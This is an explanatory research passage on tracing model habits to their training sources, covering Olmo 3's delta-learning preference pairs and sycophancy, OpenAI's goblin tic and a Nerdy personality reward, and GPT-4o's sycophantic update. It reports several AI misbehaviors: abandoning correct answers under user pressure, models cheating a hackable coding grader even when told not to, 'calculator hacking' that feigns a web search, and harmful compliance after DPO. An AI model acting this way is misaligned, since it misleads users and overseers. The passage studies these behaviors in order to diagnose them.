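Even in the judged part, the label depends partly on which models wrote the answers. The developers suspected that their first attempt with GPT-4.1 had failed because most models in the pool were so capable that their answers differed too little. They then made sure each prompt had answers from weaker models, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. A record of GPT-4.1's ratings alone would not show either rule.

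In the multi-turn pairs, the two answers differ only in the last turn of the conversation. The earlier turns have another writer, a model that either invented follow-up requests or added related questions.

Filtering also changes the preference signal. Both the GPT judge and the size rule favored longer answers, so the developers capped the length difference at 100 tokens, but only in the chat and multi-turn data. For the separate reasoning version of Olmo 3, they filtered the chosen answers, but not the rejected ones, by topic and for signs of another model's identity. If the rejected model sometimes named itself, the filter would leave its name only in rejected answers, and DPO would train the policy to avoid that name, which might be desirable.

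### A habit that no example contained

*Sycophantic agreement* means dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. Blank and colleagues measured it at each post-training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions and tried 11 objections to each answer, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. They had picked questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first, so any change made the answer worse.

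The model changed its answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate was 33% after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers then repeated DPO on parts of the data. The rate was 21% with the judged pairs alone, while with the delta-learning pairs alone it was 35% according to the main text and 38% according to the detailed results.

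Nothing in the pairs appeared to teach a model to back down. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs. In those 11, both answers accepted the correction, and the chosen one was simply the better answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also rated every pair for agreement with the user's stated views. About 5.9% of chosen answers agreed, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time. A careful reader would probably conclude that the pairs discourage sycophancy.

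The effect was also spread across many pairs. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a method that scores examples one at a time made little difference. Training on a random 10,000 delta-learning pairs gave a rate of only 14%, compared with 27% for 50,000 and 33% for 100,000, so an auditor who retrained on a small sample to save money would have seen almost none of the effect.

### Predicting the student from its teachers

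Blank and colleagues suspected that the student was learning the difference between its two teachers. They regenerated the delta-learning answers with 15 pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Llama 3 families, always pairing models from the same family, and trained a student on each set. They then tried to predict each student's rate from

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of sycophantic agreement of the chosen and rejected models. This one number accounted for 76% of the variation among the students ($R^2 = 0.76$).

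The formula comes from DPO's implicit reward. Suppose we have two answers to a prompt, one from each teacher, and don't know which is which. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models would write answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen answer is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

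This matches DPO's preference formula, $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, if the reward for an answer is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, so that reward best fits the labels. Training pushes the policy's implicit reward toward it, which makes an answer more likely if the chosen model was more likely than the rejected model to write it, whether or not the answer is good.

To predict the effect on one behavior, the researchers replace the probabilities of whole answers with the rates at which the teachers show that behavior. Qwen3 32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B on this test, so when the larger model writes the chosen answers, the value is $\ln 22.5 = 3.11$, a strong push toward backing down. If the smaller model writes them instead, the value is −3.11.

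This last step is a big approximation. The pairs almost never include a user objecting to a correct answer, so the policy has to generalize from ordinary answers to that case. The derivation gives the direction the policy should move if it does generalize, but not the reason it would.

The reversed pairs are the best test because the prompts and answers stay the same and only the labels change. Each row below compares two such students, which both started at 12.5%. The teachers' rates are in parentheses.

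| More sycophantic teacher | Less sycophantic teacher | Log-ratio | Student's rate, more sycophantic teacher chosen | Student's rate, less sycophantic teacher chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.11 | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.62 | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.54 | 17.9% | 11.9% |
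| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.23 | 6.6% | 24.5% |

The Olmo 2 row is useful because the smaller model is more sycophantic than the larger one. If students became more sycophantic whenever a larger model wrote the chosen answers, that row would show the opposite result.

In the last row, Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing its answers nearly doubled the student's sycophancy rate. Either some other difference between the models matters, or the test is too narrow to summarize how a teacher responds to pressure. A developer should therefore record the teachers' identities as well as their measured rates, since no one could look for other differences without knowing which models were used.

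Reversing the labels isn't a practical fix. The student trained on reversed Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs scored 39.3% on the full set of multiple-choice questions, while the student trained with the original labels scored 57.7%. Part of the drop came from wordy replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

The model that wrote the rejected answers matters as much for tracing as the model that wrote the chosen ones. When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, the rate rose only to 21%. Six other methods that learn by contrasting good and bad answers gave rates of 32% to 45%.

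### When many models wrote the answers

With a pool of teachers, the researchers use a weighted mean for each side:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i n_i \sigma_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of pairs in which model $i$ wrote the answer on that side, and $\sigma_i$ is that model's rate of sycophantic agreement.

Suppose a pool has two models, with rates of 20% and 5%. The first wrote 600 of the 1,000 chosen answers and 200 of the 1,000 rejected ones, and the second wrote the rest. The mean rate is 14% for the chosen answers and 8% for the rejected ones, so the log-ratio is 0.56. If each model had written half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones, the log-ratio would be zero. A list of the models in the pool would be the same in both cases, so the record has to include how many chosen and rejected answers each model wrote.

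Olmo 3's judged pairs fit the same trend as the single-pair experiments. Blank and colleagues suggest that these pairs raised sycophancy because stronger models tend to be more sycophantic and to win more comparisons. The rise was smaller because the chosen answers in a mixed pool are rarely as sycophantic overall as those from one very sycophantic teacher.

They could not do the calculation for Tülu 3, an earlier open model also from the Allen Institute that used only judged pairs, because its data did not specify which model wrote each answer. Instead, they made new data by keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Tülu 3's rate had fallen from 11% to 7% during its original DPO stage, but with the new data it rose to 27%. This confirms the effect in another model but cannot explain why the original data lowered the rate.

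### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested every major checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, ELEPHANT measures social habits such as validating the user and avoiding direct advice, and the third benchmark measures agreement with users' opinions.

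In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are mainly responsible.

Putting the two papers' results together shows where they differ. Each cell gives the rate before and after preference training.

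| Test | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank: objection that names no other answer | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Blank: objection that names a wrong answer | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Yang: rebuttal with a wrong answer, mathematics | 46.9% → 53.5% | 27.6% → 23.0% |
| Yang: rebuttal with a wrong answer, medicine | 86.7% → 82.2% | 79.6% → 69.9% |
| Yang: agreement with the user's opinions | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
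| Yang: social sycophancy | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

The wording of the objection explains much of the disagreement. SycEval's rebuttals always suggest a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. When Blank and colleagues suggested a wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in almost every time even before DPO, which left little room for an increase. The large rise appears only when the objection doesn't suggest an answer and the model has to find its own.

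A ratio such as 92% will look high on any test where the model already scored well before preference training. On Blank and colleagues' main test, the same ratio for Olmo 3 is 40%.

The papers agree more than their titles suggest about whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also find that it made Olmo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 less sycophantic on rebuttals, pooled over both subjects. Three of the four increases they found are for Olmo 3, the model that got about half of its preference data from delta learning.

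SmolLM3 is harder for Blank and colleagues' account to explain. The name of one of its two preference datasets lists the same teachers, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, yet preference training did not raise SmolLM3's score on any of the three benchmarks. However, that dataset contains answers with written-out reasoning, and Yang and colleagues ran their rebuttal test with reasoning turned off. SmolLM3's developers also used a different contrastive method. Testing the same checkpoint with reasoning on and objections that name no answer would help show whether the account applies to SmolLM3.

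Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with agreeing with users, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that Olmo 3 was trained on 17 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs.

This evidence is weaker for Olmo 3 than for the other two models. Strengthening the direction at the chosen layer barely changed how sycophantic Olmo 3's open-ended answers were, and the highest-scoring dataset was a collection of school mathematics problems. Counting a preference pair as one more example also leaves out the contrast between its two answers, which accounted for more than half of the increase in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

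Most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured seems to exist before preference training. But Olmo 3's tendency to abandon a correct answer after a bare objection came largely from its preference data. A developer who had run only the pooled rebuttal test, on which Olmo 3's score rose by 3.3 points, might reasonably have stopped examining the preference data.

### What else the teachers pass on

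Sycophancy is one of many ways in which two teachers can differ. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily style can stand in for quality. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of chosen and rejected answers with some feature, such as bullet points. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when both answers have it or neither does, will identify the chosen answer with probability

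$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, guessing from bullet points alone picks the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in how often they use bullet points stays the same.

An overall average can hide the problem. If the 80% and 30% apply to coding questions and the pattern reverses for mathematics, a dataset with equal numbers of each will show no overall gap. But a policy that can tell code from mathematics can still use the shortcut in both.

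The chosen and rejected answers in real pairs can be very easy to tell apart. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only style features, such as bold text and hash marks, ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of teachers and 100% of the time for another. Length also distinguishes the answers in some pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote the longer answer in 81% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs in a judged dataset with many writers.

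The single-pair data also produced worse students. Training on the original judged data raised a small Olmo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points. During training, students learned to separate single-pair answers much more successfully than judged ones, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain, so they haven't proved that style caused the gap.

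Using answers from nine writer models without a judge raised the average score for three of four student models, but it stayed well below the score with judged data. Olmo 3's developers found that delta-learning pairs and judged pairs each added some benefit, so mixing them may avoid some of the harm.

Traits can even pass through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In one experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

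Blank and colleagues' result is related but probably has a different mechanism, because their Qwen3 and Llama teachers changed a student from a different model family, Olmo 3. They also tested a 2026 method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which selects ordinary preference pairs that make a student act as if it had a hidden instruction. The method increased sycophancy when they selected pairs from an older preference collection, but made little difference with Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. In each of these cases, an investigator could not find the trait by reading the training text, but if they knew which model was the teacher, they would at least have a model to test.

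### Undisclosed teachers

The teacher model named in a record is often one whose own training is secret. Olmo 3's developers replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in their fine-tuning data with answers from GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data they examined came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, with recipes they could not inspect. A habit that Olmo 3 picked up from supervised fine-tuning could therefore have started in another company's preference data, in which case both explanations of sycophancy would be right, at different points in the lineage.

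A developer can't fill in missing information about a teacher model by keeping better records of its own work, but it can avoid losing more. It should record the teacher's exact version with every answer, list whatever is public about how that teacher was made, and write "unknown" for the rest. Investigators can then see where the available information ends, whereas a blank field could also mean that nobody checked.

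### What to keep

| For each pair | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Exact version of the chosen and rejected models | To test both teachers for the behavior |
| Prompts and sampling settings, including reasoning mode | To reproduce how each teacher answered |
| Writer of any earlier turns | To trace habits in the conversation itself |
| Basis of the label: a fixed rule, or a link to the judge's feedback record | To tell a bad judgment from a difference between teachers |
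| All other candidate answers, with their writers | To choose a new pair with a different judge or rule |
| Filters, and which side each applied to | To find differences that the filters created |

| For each dataset | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Number of pairs for each combination of chosen and rejected model, by subject | To calculate the weighted means |
| Each teacher's rate on important behaviors, with the exact test | To predict the direction of change before training |
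| Gaps in length and style between the two sides, by subject | To find shortcuts that cancel in the overall average |
| What is known about the teachers' own training | To follow the lineage further back |
| Training method, $\beta$, starting checkpoint and steps | To repeat the run with one teacher changed |

The most important fields take up little space. One byte is enough to identify a writer in a pool of 23 models, so recording both writers for 260,000 pairs takes about half a megabyte. Testing the teachers takes more work. In Blank and colleagues' main test, each model gives 11,000 replies to objections, or 253,000 for the whole pool, though each reply is only a letter.

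It is best to run these tests when making the data, because a provider can withdraw a closed model such as GPT-3.5, which wrote some of Olmo 3's rejected answers. No developer will anticipate every behavior worth testing, but if the teachers are open-weight, an investigator can download them years later and test for a problem that nobody noticed when the pairs were made.

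## Tracing a behavior to the reward that caused it

Investigators can use these records to trace an odd habit in a finished model back to the reward behind it. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose.

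A full investigation has seven steps, and only the sixth requires any training.

| Step | Records needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Define the behavior and count it | Responses with their model version, system prompt and date; the exact counting rule |
| 2. Find the checkpoint and conditions where it rises | Saved checkpoints; a fixed set of prompts |
| 3. Compare rewards for rollouts of the same task with and without it | Rollout text, task identifier, final reward |
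| 4. Split the reward into components | Each component's score and weight |
| 5. Re-score stored rollouts with one thing changed | The full feedback record |
| 6. Retrain without the suspect | Starting checkpoint, data, configuration, random seeds |
| 7. Look for affected outputs in later training data | A link from each training example to the rollout it came from |

### Counting goblins

OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include both words in its check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Those increases didn't seem alarming, but a bigger one came with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

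Counting even a single word requires a careful rule. When OpenAI looked for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. No particular word marks a habit such as flattery, so the investigator needs a judge to identify it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI counts 20 kinds of misbehavior with grader prompts that it freezes beforehand to keep the counts comparable.

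The prompts should stay fixed too, because how often a behavior appears in production can change even when the weights don't. For example, goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell in mid-March because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehavior rates was larger within one deployment than between adjacent ones, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An investigator could do the same with every saved checkpoint to see where the behavior starts to increase.

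The method works only if the test conditions resemble production. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test setup and production.

Testing the model from before training is also important. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports repetition scores of 13.58 and 7.52 for policies trained with two different reward methods. The original model scored 11.51, so the first method added about two points and the second removed about four. Without the original score, a reader could think the first method had added all six points of the difference.

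### Where the habit was concentrated

OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality supplied 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses supplied the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.68}{0.3415} \approx 78$$

Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. For example, if 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would have 667 of them, or roughly one for every four responses. The other 97,500 would have 333, or one for every 293.

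This gave OpenAI a place to look, but the ratio alone doesn't show that a reward caused the behavior. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might lead a model to mention goblins even if no reward had ever favored them. To test whether the prompt or the reward is responsible, an investigator can give the same prompt to checkpoints from before and after the suspect training. OpenAI tracked mention rates during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and both rose. A fixed prompt can't explain a rise over time, so training must have contributed.

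### Comparing rollouts of the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out.

Comparing within a task matters because some tasks naturally produce more goblins than others. In this invented example, the reward is completely indifferent to them:

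| Task | Average reward with "goblin" | Average reward without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fantasy story | 8.0 (12 rollouts) | 8.0 (4 rollouts) |
| Tax question | 5.0 (1 rollout) | 5.0 (15 rollouts) |
| Both tasks pooled | 7.8 | 5.6 |

The fantasy stories have more goblins and also get higher scores, so the pooled averages make a goblin appear to be worth two points.

OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward scored creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. This percentage doesn't measure how large the preference was within each dataset. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of datasets, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more of 21 would favor creatures about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance in a larger audit.

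However, an investigator who checks many rewards will find some false leads. Among 20 independent rewards that neither favor nor penalize the behavior, the chance that at least one would look this suspicious is about 23%. This is less of a worry here because OpenAI suspected its personality training before it made the comparison.

Finding no preference for the behavior doesn't rule out the training data as the cause either. Olmo 3's preference labels didn't favor sycophancy, but the model learned it from the difference between its two teachers.

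### Splitting the reward

A reward often has several components, and their effects on an update can be separated exactly. Suppose the reward is $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the score from component $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Under the group-relative formula, a rollout's advantage is then

$$A = \sum_k \frac{w_k (r_k - m_k)}{s}$$

where $m_k$ is the group's average score on component $k$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Each term in the sum is one component's contribution.

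In this invented group, correctness has a weight of 1 and personality has a weight of 0.5:

| Rollout | Correctness score | Personality score | Advantage from correctness | Advantage from personality | Total advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (mentions a goblin) | 5 | 9 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The goblin answer is the least correct of the four, but training encourages it as strongly as the most correct one. An investigator with only the total rewards couldn't tell that the two answers got their advantages in different ways.

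*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, recommends checking the reward's components first whenever the reward rises while evaluation results fall. In one run it describes, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped.

A reward's name can be misleading. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained with several rewards, including one for "faithfulness". Without that reward, the model's accuracy at detecting scientific claims rose from 84.75% to 99%. An investigator looking for the cause of the lower accuracy might easily have skipped this reward because of its name. The researchers kept it anyway, on the grounds that it helps reduce logical errors.

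### Re-scoring with the goblin removed

A reward for nerdy playfulness will tend to favor playful answers, which may use the word "goblin" more often. OpenAI's comparison therefore doesn't show whether the reward favored the word or the playful style of the answers containing it.

Re-scoring could settle whether the reward favored the word "goblin" or the style around it. The investigator would take stored rollouts that mention a goblin, change only that word ("a little goblin in your parser" becomes "a little bug in your parser"), and run the original scorer on both versions. If the score fell, the word itself was earning reward. If the score stayed the same, the style was responsible, and the reward could still encourage some other tic after creature words were filtered out. OpenAI doesn't report a test like this.

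The investigator can also keep the rollouts and change the scorer, for example by deleting one criterion from a judge's prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a prompted judge or a trained reward model. A reward model may have no written criteria to delete, so editing the rollouts might be the only option.

Random variation in the judge's scores can produce a false lead, so the first re-scoring should keep everything the same. If each score has a standard deviation of about one point across runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which would hide a small preference in any single pair. Averaging over 400 pairs reduces this to about 0.07 points, so a preference of 0.2 points would be clear.

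After re-scoring, the investigator has to recalculate the advantages for the whole group. Even then, the result only shows which of the old policy's answers the changed reward would have favored. A policy trained on the changed reward from the start would soon have written different answers.

### Retraining without the suspect

The most direct test is to repeat the training without the suspected reward. The reward in *ReFIne* (2025) is a sum of four components, each with a weight of 0.25, so the test sets one weight to zero and keeps the other training settings the same. A single run took about two days, so *ReFIne* ran the test only on its smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

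Removing a reward can show which behaviors it prevented as well as which it taught. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trains a model to follow harmless instructions in outside data and reject harmful ones. The model refused too much when trained without the reward for following harmless instructions, and complied too readily without the reward for rejecting harmful ones. Similarly, if a developer removed the whole Nerdy reward, the model might stop mentioning goblins but also become less playful. A better experiment would keep the reward but calculate it from copies of the rollouts with the creature words replaced.

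One retraining run may not be enough to show that a reward caused a behavior, because results vary by chance. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding problems with a grader that could be cheated. With one method, the cheating rate under the default prompt averaged 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points. With that much variation, the behavior could fall by half after a suspect reward was removed, even if the reward had no effect on it.

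OpenAI reports no controlled retraining to isolate the cause of the goblin mentions. It both removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a drop in goblin mentions in a later model won't show which change was responsible. There is still good evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed, because it favored creature words and mentions rose during the training that used it. But no one has published the size of its effect.

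### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred.

The production figures look less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Both sets of figures can be right, since one follows a model through training and the other compares two released products. But the production figures suggest that the habit spread mostly to other informal personalities, or that those personalities had rewards that favored similar language.

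Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of spread directly by fine-tuning small models on answers that all mentioned goblins. They trained each model with one system prompt and then tested it with others.

| Training | Mentions under the training prompts | Mentions under other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goblin answers under special prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Goblin answers with no system prompt, then under the special prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

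The first row averages three prompts, and the habit barely spread beyond them. Training with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also kept the goblin habit mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. The habit spread widely when the model had already learned it without a system prompt. It also spread when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", where Qwen3-4B's rate was 56.0% under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

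These results raise the possibility that OpenAI's models already had a mild goblin habit by default, which helped the effects of the Nerdy training spread. But the results come from supervised fine-tuning of much smaller models, and reinforcement learning may behave differently. In the same paper's coding experiment, models learned to cheat under an expert-programmer prompt. They cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% of the time under one that told them not to cheat.

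### When rewarded answers become training data

A habit can outlast the reward that caused it if developers train on answers that contain it. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain a tic. The tic becomes more common in rollouts, and those rollouts become examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model starts with the tic.

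A small preference can compound quickly in such a loop. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a tic, and answers with the tic are 1.5 times as likely as those without it to enter the next fine-tuning set. If each new model produces the tic as often as it appears in its training data, about 7% of answers will contain it after five rounds.

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. As a workaround in Codex, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention goblins and several other animals unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back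 to Haunt Us’*.

Reused answers are a likely explanation for GPT-5.5's goblins, but the search doesn't prove it. A large dataset will contain some goblins anyway, in fantasy stories for example, so the count needs to be compared with one from data that predates the reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still used the Nerdy reward. If it did, the reward could have contributed directly as well as through reused answers.

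If each fine-tuning example were linked to its original rollout, the developer could find every example that came from Nerdy training, including those with the same style but no creatures, and compare training with and without them. Filtering by word removes legitimate fantasy stories and misses any tic that nobody thought to search for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post about the episode, points out that OpenAI noticed this habit because it involved a single noun. A gradual change in how often a model uses its tools would be much harder to spot. When there is no word to search for or link to follow, gradient methods can sometimes estimate which examples contributed to a behavior.

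### Where the first goblins came from

A reward can only reinforce what the policy already writes at least occasionally. The Nerdy reward can therefore explain why goblins became more common, but not why the model first wrote about them. OpenAI says it first saw the pattern clearly after the GPT-5.1 launch, but that it may have started earlier. Gizmodo reported in spring 2026 that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year, which would mean they appeared months before GPT-5.1.

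OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favored goblins in particular. The scorer might have learned the association from its own training data, or its instructions might have encouraged whimsical metaphors. The scorer's prompt and lineage would help distinguish these explanations. To find the origin of the habit itself, an investigator would need to run the same count on older checkpoints, going back to the pretrained model if necessary.

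### GPT-4o and the problem of several changes at once

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious problem but had much less success isolating the cause. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which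 had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so those tests could easily have missed a small increase.

Even good tests of each change alone can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 2 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 1.2 points in favor of the flattering one. The honest answer still scores 0.8 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher with both.

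This also makes it hard to identify the cause afterward. Removing either change from the combined update would fix the problem, so an investigator who tried only one removal might conclude that the other change was harmless. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs, and ten changes would take 1,024. A practical compromise is to remove one change at a time from the full update and add each one separately to the old model. For ten changes, that takes 20 runs, plus the two models the developer already has.

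The rollback isolated the update as a whole, because the earlier version of GPT-4o gave more balanced answers, but it couldn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI names the thumbs-up reward as a likely contributor because user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report comparing scores on matched rollouts or retraining without either one. The evidence implicating the Nerdy reward is stronger because OpenAI did at least compare that reward's scores on matched rollouts.

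## Tracing a behavior to individual training examples

Comparing matched rollouts can show that a reward favored a habit, but not which rollouts caused the model to learn it. The surest way to find out is to remove one example, repeat the training and measure the difference. Testing every example in a dataset of 260,000 preference pairs this way would take 260,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the differences instead. They call this *attribution*. The estimates are useful when a fairly small group of similar examples causes a behavior. They are much less reliable in reinforcement learning, or when the cause is spread across a whole dataset.

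### Scoring examples with gradients

The gradient of a loss lists, for each of the model's weights, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss on example $z$, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss on a sample of the behavior. The second loss is low when the model is likely to produce that sample. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on $z$ also makes the behavior more likely.

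TracIn adds up this effect over every step $t$ that used the example, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Snapshot of Influence*:

$$\sum_t \eta_t \; g_b(\theta_t)\cdot g_z(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's weights at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_z = (2, 1)$ and $g_b = (3, -1)$. Their dot product is $6 - 1 = 5$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the behavior by about 0.05.

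Influence functions, an older method, estimate where training would have ended up without the example. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ raises the loss on the behavior by roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_b^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples constrain the weights more, so a single example shifts them less. If the loss in the two-weight model has a curvature of 8 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the product becomes $6/8 - 1 = -0.25$. The influence function then suggests that the example discouraged the behavior, while TracIn suggests that the example encouraged it.

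For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about 49 quintillion entries, so practical versions rely on approximations. The formula also assumes that the model has finished training on a fixed dataset.

### Scoring examples with a probe

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading text, instead of gradients. They studied a fault that arose naturally in Olmo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it complied if the request included a formatting instruction. Its compliance rate on a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words rose from 0% to 95%.

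The researchers collected 150 prompts that showed this change. For each prompt, they ran the refusal and the harmful answer through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each text, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is the *probe*, a direction associated with the behavior. For every preference pair, they then subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between its difference and the probe, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

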